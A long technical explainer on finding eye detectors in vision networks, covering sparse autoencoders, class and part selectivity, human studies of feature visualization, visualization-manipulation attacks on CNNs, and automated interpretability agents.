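If the "wheel" feature comes early in the list and "bicycle wheel" comes late, some of these reconstructions include the general feature but not the specific one. In those reconstructions, the error for the patch above is 2 if "wheel" is inactive and 1 if it is active. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on bicycles.

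Beattie and colleagues found that the Matryoshka version raised the average AP on ADE20K from 0.224 to 0.319. Greater sparsity might explain some of the gain, because the Matryoshka version used an average of 6.5 active features per patch, compared with 379 for the standard version. In tests with objects removed from everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues found that the Matryoshka version scored lower overall but kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the others declined beyond moderate sizes.

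Archetypal autoencoders are meant to reduce the differences between training runs. They require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This rules out directions far from anything the network produces, so the features can vary less between runs. Consistent features can still be wrong, though, since every run could merge eyes with eyelids.

Matching-pursuit autoencoders change how features become active by selecting them one at a time. The encoder selects the feature that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. In the two-neuron example, the flower direction overlaps with an eye by 0.7, but after the encoder subtracts "eye", nothing remains to activate "flower". This makes it easier to represent parts that resemble each other, but does not by itself prevent absorption. If the list already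 contains "bicycle wheel", that feature fits the bicycle patch best, and subtracting it leaves nothing to activate "wheel". Neither Beattie and colleagues nor Klotz and colleagues included archetypal or matching-pursuit autoencoders in the comparisons described here, so the argument for using them to find eyes is based mainly on their design.

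## Whether one eye detector serves all classes

Finding a neuron or direction that detects eyes well doesn't establish which classes' eyes it responds to. A global eye detector would be a building block for hundreds of classes, while a detector for husky eyes would be closer to a small template for one breed.

### Why training might produce either kind

An eye detector shared across classes has far more examples to learn from than one for a single class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, or roughly 1,300 per class. Nearly 400 of the classes are animals, so about half a million photographs could help train a shared eye detector, compared with about 1,300 for a husky eye detector. Sharing one detector also leaves more channels free for other features.

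But a global detector cannot separate two breeds by itself. After softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two classes depends only on the difference between their scores:

p₁ / p₂ = e^(s₁ − s₂)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky equal scores for "Siberian husky", "malamute" and "school bus", so each has a probability of one third. A global eye detector that adds 2 to both dog scores changes the probabilities to about 47, 47 and 6 percent. Increasing its weight equally for both dogs would lower the bus's probability further but leave the dogs tied. Many huskies have pale blue eyes and malamutes have brown ones, so a detector for blue dog eyes could add another 2 to the husky's score alone. The husky's probability would then rise to about 87 percent.

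A network could have both general and class-specific eye detectors at different depths. An early channel might respond to any eye, and a later one might combine it with grey fur to respond to husky eyes. Concepts tend to become more complex with depth. In both a ResNet-50 and several vision transformers, *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found mostly colours in the early layers, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end. This trend doesn't show how many classes share a feature, because even a complex feature such as a face can be useful for recognizing hundreds of classes.

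### What class selectivity measures

Researchers often describe a unit by its class selectivity, which compares its mean response to its preferred class with its mean response to all the others:

class selectivity = (μ_preferred − μ_rest) / (μ_preferred + μ_rest)

The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The same formula measures part selectivity if μ_preferred is the mean response to eyes and μ_rest is the mean response to other patches.

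Here are two invented units, tested on patches from ten kinds of animal, with equally many eyes from each:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response to dog eyes | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean response to the eyes of the other nine animals | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean response to other patches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part selectivity, dog photographs only | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Part selectivity, all ten animals | 0.82 | 0.35 |
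| Class selectivity on eye patches | 0 | 0.85 |

If a network has one unit that detects eyes in all classes and another that detects only dog eyes, the two will look almost the same on dog photographs. Ranking units by class selectivity would put the dog-eye detector at the top but miss the general eye detector, because it would have the same score as a unit that responds equally to everything.

Measuring B over whole photographs can also make it look unselective. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos average each channel's entire map before they calculate class selectivity. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions. If a dog's eye fills one of them and B responds with 0.5 at the other 168, its average is 0.53 for dogs and 0.50 for everything else, so its class selectivity is only 0.03. An eye detector that stayed at exactly zero elsewhere would avoid this problem,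 but few real channels stay at zero.

### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

High class selectivity can mislead in the other direction too. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same 233 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 5,000 neurons in the two fully connected layers after it. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

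One neuron in the first fully connected layer seems at first to detect Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest photographs that show Monarchs | 98% |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch photographs among those 60 | 5% (59 of 1,241) |
| Share of Monarch photographs that give no response at all | 5.8% |
| Best informedness | 0.82 |

Informedness is the share of Monarchs above a threshold minus the share of other photographs above it, so a perfect detector scores 1. Even with a score of 0.82, the neuron is a poor detector because Monarchs are so rare. For example, a threshold exceeded by 90 percent of Monarchs and 8 percent of other photographs would give this score, but the photographs above it would include about 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 others. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 percent of the photographs above the neuron's actual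 best threshold show something other than a Monarch.

No unit responded more strongly to every member of its class than to everything else. In the unit that came closest, another Monarch neuron, only 8 percent of Monarch photographs produced a stronger response than every photograph of something else. Yet in the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity above 0.9. Units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors were also no better at separating buses from other objects.

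These results are strong evidence against neurons that detect whole object classes, but not against global part detectors, which should fail such tests because they serve many classes. Channel 183 of the last convolutional layer shows how a class-based label can miss a shared feature. Volunteers said that images generated to excite it showed dogs, and the photograph that excited it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean response was "monitor". A channel that responds to some views of many breeds may have no single breed with a high average.

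### Networks trained to be less selective

Gale and colleagues examined networks after ordinary training, so they could not tell whether class-selective units were necessary. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the network learns to minimize:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

The mean covers all convolutional channels. A negative α penalizes class selectivity, and a positive one rewards it.

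In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm than penalizing it. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. In a smaller network trained on ten classes, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

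The penalty might only have moved class-selective features from single channels to combinations of channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. So the penalty did more than move the features in most of the network, but class information remained easy to extract near the output.

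This makes it unlikely that a classifier needs a separate detector for each class, but it does not show that global part detectors replace them, because the penalty also discourages global detectors. If unit A had an average response of 5.0 for each of 400 animal classes and 0.5 for each of 600 others, its class selectivity would be 0.37, because it still responds more to animals than to classes such as buses. A network with almost no class selectivity would have to weaken units like A too, and represent eyes in a more distributed way, if at all.

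### One channel for the heads of 200 species

An experiment with bird photographs provides direct evidence that classes share part detectors. In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) searched a network like AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet, for channels that locate the parts of birds. Their 11,788 photographs showed 200 species and had labels for the positions of 15 parts. The network had not been trained on these labels.

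For each of the 256 channels in the last pooling layer, they used backpropagation to calculate how the channel's total activation would change with each pixel. Pixels with large gradients tend to form clusters, so they fitted two clusters to each gradient map and took the centre of the more prominent one as the channel's estimate of a position. They then chose the best channel for each part:

k* = arg min_k Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − zᵢ‖²

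Here μᵢₖ is the position estimated from channel k in photograph i, and zᵢ is the true position of the part. Summing a channel's activations first requires only one backward pass per channel, instead of one for each of its 36 positions.

On new photographs, the average error was 16 percent of the diagonal of the box around the bird. An earlier method that copied part positions from similar photographs had an error of 18 percent. The same search in a network trained only on the bird photographs had an error of 36 percent. Broad training on ImageNet therefore seems to produce more useful part channels than training only on birds, although ImageNet also has over 100 times as many photographs, which might explain the difference.

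The 15 parts shared only five channels:

| Channel | Parts for which it was the best match |
|---|---|
| 208 | Both eyes, beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat, breast |
| 171 | Belly, both legs |
| 73 | Both wings |
| 6 | Back |
| 54 | Tail |

Channel 208 is best described as a bird-head detector. It gives the same position for both eyes, and it was most accurate for the throat. Its error for the eyes was 13 percent of the diagonal of the box around the bird, or about 47 pixels for a box of 300 by 200 pixels. This is accurate enough to be useful for locating a head but not an eye.

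The experiment is good evidence that one channel can serve many bird species. It does not show that channel 208 responds to the heads of dogs or people, because the researchers selected channels separately for each dataset. They also found channels for the noses, heads and bodies of dogs. Testing channel 208 on the dog photographs would have been a simple way to check whether it was global or specific to birds.

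*Neural Activation Constellations* (2015) extended the idea by treating every channel as a proposal for a part, without part labels, and showed a bird-head detector found this way. Such a method can help find parts that nobody has thought to annotate, but a researcher looking for eyes still needs labelled eyes to check the result.

### Searching for a global eye detector

A search for a global detector should compare many animals from the start. Looking at the top few images is risky, as channel 151 showed when its top nine images contained only human faces. A better procedure is:

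1. Collect equally many eye patches from animals with different surroundings, such as dogs, cats, birds, lizards and people. Scale the eyes to the same size.
2. Collect other patches from the same heads, including ears, nostrils and plain fur, feathers or skin.
3. Run all the patches through the network and record each channel's peak response near the centre.
4. Calculate part selectivity separately for each animal, and rank the channels by their lowest result.
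5. Measure average precision for each animal on new photographs, then remove the best channel and see which class scores fall.

The table shows three invented channels.

| Channel | Dog eyes | Cat eyes | Bird eyes | Lizard eyes | Human eyes | Other head patches | Highest selectivity | Lowest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
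| Q | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| R | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Q responds most strongly and is the most selective for a single animal, but it detects only dog eyes. R responds to eyes of every kind, but also to everything else on a head. Only P is a candidate for a global eye detector, and it still has to pass the test with buttons and dark circles.

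The same table works for sparse autoencoder features. Class-specific eye features may result from feature splitting, though, so it is worth repeating the search with a smaller autoencoder.

### Searching for a class-specific one

A class-specific detector may respond to too few photographs to stand out in a general search, so it makes more sense to start from one class score and work backwards. A channel's contribution to the score S is approximately

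contribution = Σ a(x, y) · ∂S/∂a(x, y)

where the sum runs over the positions in the channel's map. A channel contributes a lot if it is active and the score is sensitive to it. For huskies, the search has four steps:

1. Run many husky photographs through the network and average each channel's contribution to the "Siberian husky" score.
2. Calculate the contributions of the same channels, on the same photographs, to the scores of similar classes such as "malamute". Rank the channels by the difference.
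3. For the highest-ranked channels, find the husky photographs in which the contribution is largest, and crop them to the region responsible.
4. Use these crops as starting images for activation maximization, or as the reference patches for a method such as VITAL.

If a global eye channel contributes 2.0 to both "husky" and "malamute", and a blue-eye channel contributes 1.2 to "husky" and 0.1 to "malamute", ranking by the husky score alone puts the global channel first, even though it doesn't help separate the two breeds. The subtraction in step 2 puts the blue-eye channel first, because its difference is 1.1 and the global channel's is 0.

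*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) provides a model for step 3. It selects example photographs by how much a channel contributes to a particular class, not by how active the channel is. For each of two filters in VGG-16, it shows separate sets of photographs for the three classes to which the filter contributes most on average. Comparing these sets can show that a filter plays different roles in different classes.

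Pictures chosen this way cannot prove that a channel is class-specific. If every photograph shows a husky, even a channel that detects eyes of all classes will yield only husky eyes. The researcher has to return to the table of responses and check that the channel barely responds to other animals' eyes.

### Shared and specific features in current models

Recent networks and autoencoders contain features of both kinds. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built ImageNet classifiers in which each feature's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly. The layers have no biases, and each one scales its output by how closely the input aligns with the weights, so for any one photograph the network is equivalent to a weighted sum. A sparse autoencoder inside the network describes each position with a few features, and the later layers receive only this description.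 The features' contributions therefore add up to the class score. This design lowers accuracy by less than 3 percent.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed their network so that all classes draw on one list of features, but nothing in the design forces any particular feature to serve several classes. Features that do recur across classes include wheels, muzzles and helmets. In one case, the network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Features for a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs contributed to both scores, while one other feature contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". The shared features explain why the network confused the two sports, and it could use the exclusive ones to separate them, as with the two kinds of eye detector in the husky example.

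*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compared one list of features shared by all classes with separate lists for each class. For a task with 101 classes, one autoencoder learned 505 shared features, while the other methods learned five concepts per class. The shared features reproduced the outputs of both tested networks most faithfully, although errors remained in the predicted probabilities. Each class could draw on all 505 shared features but on only five of its own, so the result is evidence that sharing is efficient but does not prove that most features are global.

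*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest contrast between a narrow and a broad feature, again in birds. The researchers trained an autoencoder on CLIP's summaries of bird photographs and counted how often each of two features was active for each species. Feature 511 was active in 97 percent of photographs of western gulls and at least 70 percent for several other gulls, but in almost no photographs of warblers or hummingbirds. Feature 3067, which seemed to respond to a white throat and black eyes, was active for three species that are not closely related: 60 percent of ringed kingfishers, 23 percent of scissor-tailed flycatchers and 13 percent of Laysan albatrosses.

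Both features come from the same layer, so depth alone does not determine how specific a feature is. Neither is a good candidate for an eye detector. Feature 3067 misses 40 percent of the photographs of even its best species, and its five most frequent species include three other kingfishers and a flycatcher, so it is less general than its description suggests. The autoencoder also receives only one summary per photograph, so it cannot locate the eye.

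Some neurons in transformers are also strongly linked to particular classes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced the neurons in each layer that most influenced the output. In most layers, certain neurons appeared much more often for photographs of one class than for others. These neurons may detect something specific to that class, but a neuron that detects a part shared by many classes would also appear often if the class depended heavily on that part.

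A theory by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) suggests which eye detectors are most likely to have their own neuron. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, they looked for neurons with matching responses in separately trained networks, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Networks with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many matches. For one family of vision models, a language model judged from example images whether each neuron responded to a single coherent thing. As the models grew, the share of neurons judged to do so rose among the matched neurons and fell among the rest.

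To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has limited capacity to give features their own neurons and uses it for the features that reduce the loss most. Less useful features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from one network to another. If this applies to eyes, a global eye feature should get its own neuron in a fairly small network, because it helps with hundreds of classes. A feature for husky eyes helps with only a few, so it might share neurons until the network is much larger. The researchers saw a similar shift in language models, where matched neurons in larger models responded more often to specialized text such as code and mathematics. Matching neurons across vision models of different sizes, then testing them on the eyes of many animals, would show whether global eye features get their own neurons in smaller networks than specialized ones do.

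## Whether a visualization shows what a neuron detects

A search for an eye detector starts from the images that excite a channel most, but a channel rarely responds that strongly. In the curve channel 3b:379, for example, positive activations become roughly exponentially rarer as they get larger. If a channel's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, those above a value t make up this share of the total:

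share = (1 + t/μ) · e^(−t/μ)

The strongest 1 percent of positive activations lie above 4.6μ and contribute only 5.6 percent of the total activation. Out of a million positive activations, the top nine contribute about 0.01 percent. Later layers therefore receive most of their input from moderate and weak responses, which the top images don't show. A channel might respond to eyes at its maximum activation, and to nostrils, buttons and knots in wood at half that level.

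### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much these extreme images help people predict a channel's response. Each trial concerned one channel of InceptionV1. In the main version, the participant saw nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it very little, either all optimized or all photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, excites the channel more. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

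| Images shown as a guide | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only | 65% | 73% |

Optimized images helped, but photographs helped more, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts did no better than other people.

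Participants could succeed without knowing what the channel detects. If all nine photographs show dogs' faces, someone who thinks the channel detects dogs' eyes will correctly choose a dog over a bus, even if the channel detects fur. The researchers also made the task as easy as possible by taking both new photographs from the extremes, and they warn that people may do worse with less extreme ones.

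### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Google Research argues that optimized images separate the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants, in five groups of 50, tried to choose the copy that still excited the channel more.

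| Images shown as a guide | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other combinations | 66–67% |

Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave the right answer 63 percent of the time, without any guide images. People who saw optimized images scored only about 4 percentage points higher. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, which nearly identifies the cause, and did no better. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the public.

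This is good evidence that people learn little about causes from optimized images, at least from those made with the method tested. It is weaker evidence about eyes in particular, because the square covers about 16 percent of an image 224 pixels wide and can hide both eyes and much of the muzzle at once.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the choice between two photographs, this time to compare nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more room to give each feature its own unit.

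The researchers tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. A network's size, training data and accuracy on ImageNet made no useful difference, and people were right less often for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than for GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than optimized images. This was true even for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, although its optimized images helped more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50.

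The researchers then repeated the test on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one from CLIP. They kept the same guide images but had people choose between less extreme photographs. When the photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply with natural guide images and fell close to chance with optimized ones. With natural guide images, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had understood well with the most extreme photographs often became hard to predict.

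A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of others do, so the guide images stop being useful well before the response becomes weak. The test may be unfair if it shows people a kind of image that the guides never did. The researchers reply that each unit's activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak to suggest a second kind of behavior. But a smooth distribution can still contain two kinds of image, such as the dog faces and flowers of AlexNet's channel 2.

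Newer visualization methods may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a covered-square experiment with 174 people that included MACO, in which both the visualization method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. Görgün and colleagues had 58 people describe optimized images in a word or short phrase. The median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO. But VITAL builds its images from a neuron's top patches, so viewers may understand the images better and still learn nothing about the neuron's moderate responses.

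*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures more directly whether people know where a feature responds. A participant clicks on an image, and the score depends on the activation at that point, p, compared with the mean activation, p_μ:

- If p is below p_μ, the score is 0.5 − 0.5(p_μ − p)/p_μ.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

If the mean activation is 0.2, clicking where the activation is 0.6 scores 0.75, and clicking where it is 0.1 scores 0.25. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for an eye detector would often click in the wrong place, even though they could still tell a dog from a bus. Participants also describe features in their own words, and a separate score measures how well the descriptions match the images.

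### A network with false visualizations

In all these experiments, the networks were as training had left them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They started from InceptionV1's output unit for feathers, F, and its unit for donuts, D. They added a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by gradient ascent. A new unit, A, then combines them:

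B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

If k is a large number such as 100, A behaves like this:

| Input | F | D | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image with traces of a feather | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image with traces of a donut | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

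When the input is a photograph, A detects feathers. But gradient ascent starts from noise, which the added classifier classifies as artificial, so the search can increase A's activation only by drawing a donut. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer the visualization of a different class in this way. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. The share of ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the added classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for an artificial image.

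The other method needs no classifier. It adds filters with a bias so negative that no photograph in the training set activates them. Even in ordinary networks, optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so they activate the added filters, which then determine what the visualization shows. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

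Other researchers have extended these manipulations. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone who alters a network can make its top dataset examples misleading as well as its optimized images. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both kinds of image at once in AlexNet and ResNet-50. Circuits were partly robust to that attack, but a further version could make them misleading too. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that changes the optimized images more convincingly and preserves more of the network's accuracy.

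The manipulations matter most when an auditor has to rely on pictures from a network that someone else built. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary networks, because nothing in training pushes a network toward a deliberate trick like the donut circuit.

### Whether optimized images and photographs take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimized "cat" image shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated rank correlations between activations and scaled the results:

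similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

r_opt is the correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, r_same is between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.25. A similarity of 1 means that an optimized image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other.

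The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. These layers include mixed3a and mixed3b, where the circuits team reported its first eye detectors.

Unnatural colours and repeated motifs may explain some of this, since they would change many activations even if the image contained the right parts. The test also covered only output units and one visualization method. An image optimized for an eye channel in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers before it reaches that channel, so the network may process it more like a natural image. Still, if an optimized image of a cat contains eyes, we can't conclude that eye detectors in the middle layers help the network recognize real cats.

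### What the strongest image can guarantee

Better maximization methods cannot completely solve the problem. To prove this, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose that visualization works perfectly and yields the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. A user then tries to predict the activation for any new image.

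Even without looking at the pictures, the user can guess the value halfway between the extremes. The error is then at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

According to the theorem, the pictures cannot guarantee a smaller error. For any rule the user follows to turn pictures into predictions, and any unit they start with, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualizations for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some image. The pictures also cannot guarantee that the user will know whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

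An example with weighted sums shows why. Suppose two units respond to an eye and a snout, each with a strength from 0 to 1:

- Unit 1 computes 0.9 × eye + 0.1 × snout.
- Unit 2 computes 0.1 × eye + 0.9 × snout.

Units 1 and 2 are most active when the eye and snout are both present and least active when neither is, so their visualizations are the same. But an eye alone produces an activation of 0.9 in unit 1 and 0.1 in unit 2. Similarly, the optimized image for the dog-head unit 4b:409 includes eyes but does not show how much they contribute to the unit's activation.

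The extremes determine every other value only for very simple functions, such as a linear function of one input. If the user knows that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes, they can at least tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem describes the worst case, not how often optimized images mislead people in practice. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues predicted responses well above chance. The theorem also assumes that the user knows only the extremes, but someone who measures the unit's response to other images has more information.

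### Using the picture as a hypothesis

Defenders of visualization can accept most of this criticism. Google Research wrote in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does. On this view, an optimized image full of eyes is a reason to test whether the channel detects eyes.

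One test is to label real patches from the whole range of activations. Suppose a channel gives these results on 100,000 patches:

| Activation | Patches | Share showing an eye | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| 20 to 30 | 900 | 70% | 630 |
| 10 to 20 | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Below 10 | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |

At a threshold of 30, the neuron detects only 2 percent of the 4,328 eyes, even though its top patches make it look like an excellent eye detector. At a threshold of 10, it detects 58 percent of them, but three quarters of its detections are not eyes. A researcher can get a reasonable estimate of the number of eyes in each row by labelling 100 random patches from the row and multiplying the fraction that are eyes by the size of the row.

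*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) takes a similar approach to checking descriptions of neurons. It uses importance sampling, which shows people the most informative images more often and corrects for this in the final average. This cut labelling costs about thirtyfold and, with other improvements, reduced the estimated cost of a study from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, performed best of the five methods tested. This result is plausible if a neuron's moderate responses often come from several different things.

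The choice among optimized images can also bias the evidence. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain responses, including those of a region that responds to faces. Every run for this region produced something like a face, but the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest one. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. That makes sense for illustration, but a researcher who expects eyes and picks the picture with the clearest eyes is selecting evidence to fit the hypothesis. It is safer to keep the images from every run and record how many contain eyes.

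Drawn or edited images can then separate features that usually occur together, and ablation can show whether the network uses the channel. The defenders' reply is convincing for the curve detectors, which the circuits team tested with drawings and ordinary photographs. It is less convincing for the eye detectors, which the team examined far less thoroughly.

### Separating an eye from its rivals

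If a channel's optimized image shows two dark eyes surrounded by brown fur, the channel might respond to an eye, a dark disc, fur, a whole face, or two dark spots a certain distance apart. As in the earlier search, a plain black disc distinguishes a disc detector from detectors of eyes, fur or faces, and an eye without any fur distinguishes an eye detector from detectors of fur or faces. The table gives a test image for each remaining pair.

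| Explanations to separate | Test image | Explanation that predicts a strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Eye or two-eye spacing | One eye cut out without any fur | Eye |
| Dark disc or two-eye spacing | One black disc on a plain background | Dark disc |
| Fur or whole face | Fur from an animal's side | Fur |
| Fur or two-eye spacing | Fur from an animal's side | Fur |
| Whole face or two-eye spacing | Two eyes at their usual distance on a plain background | Two-eye spacing |

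Four test images are enough for all ten pairs, but the researcher should add an intact face as a control. Without it, the researcher couldn't distinguish a face detector from a channel that detects something else, because both should respond weakly to all four images.

The researcher should compare the highest activation in each map rather than the average. An ordinary eye detector responds to each eye separately, so two eyes raise the average twice as much as one, which could make the detector look sensitive to the spacing between them.

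Suppose the highest activations are 40 for the face, 12 for one eye, 10 for one disc, 31 for two eyes and 3 for fur. A strong response seems to require two eyes, but any pair of dark spots might produce one. If two discs as far apart as the eyes give 29, whether the spots are eyes makes little difference to the response. If the spacing matters, moving the discs further apart should lower the response. If it stays at 29, the channel may respond to any image with more than one disc.

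These images also need to include some that activate the channel moderately. The researcher can reduce the contrast of an eye until the activation falls by half, then compare it with ordinary patches that produce the same activation. If most of those patches show nostrils and buttons, the channel is not a good eye detector, even if a clear eye activates it most.

### Automated experimenters

A network may have thousands of channels, so researchers have begun using language models to plan and run such tests. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for methods that describe functions, provided early evidence that these agents could form hypotheses and design experiments to check them. However, the agents could not adequately explain many of the functions.

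An agent called MAIA applies the approach to vision. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes instructions for a version that labels one neuron or concept at a time. The agent can retrieve the real images that activate the neuron most, generate images from text, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation for any image. It writes short programs to run one to three prompts or edits at a time, looks at the results and revises its hypothesis. After 25 rounds, it has to give a description and a short label.

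For the channel above, such an agent might see dogs' faces among the top images and propose that the channel detects dog eyes. It could then generate an image of a black button on brown cloth, edit the eyes out of a dog photograph, and compare the activations.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA with more flexible code and with tools that summarize what images have in common and describe the regions that activate a unit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to study circuits in language models. In each round, the agent must propose three to five explanations before choosing its next experiments. The same rule would help an agent looking for eye detectors, because it would have to consider alternatives such as discs and fur before testing its favourite explanation.

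An agent that starts from the images that activate a neuron most strongly can still miss the same things as a person, so it should also receive real images that activate the neuron moderately. When an image generator removes a dog's eyes, it may alter the muzzle too. Simple drawings are more reliable for testing how the neuron responds to discs and their spacing.

Some automated checks cannot distinguish an eye detector from a dark-disc detector. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images of a proposed concept and calculates the share that strongly activate the neuron. If 90 of 100 generated eyes do, the score is 0.9. A dark-disc detector could get the same score, so the agent would also have to check that the neuron responds weakly to dark discs that are not eyes.

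*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) includes this kind of negative evidence in a study of monkey visual neurons. It uses a digital twin, a network that predicts the neurons' responses. A language model describes the images that most excite a neuron and those that most suppress it, and the researchers generate new images from both descriptions to test whether the twin responds as predicted. Testing an eye detector this way would require a third set of images, chosen to produce moderate responses.
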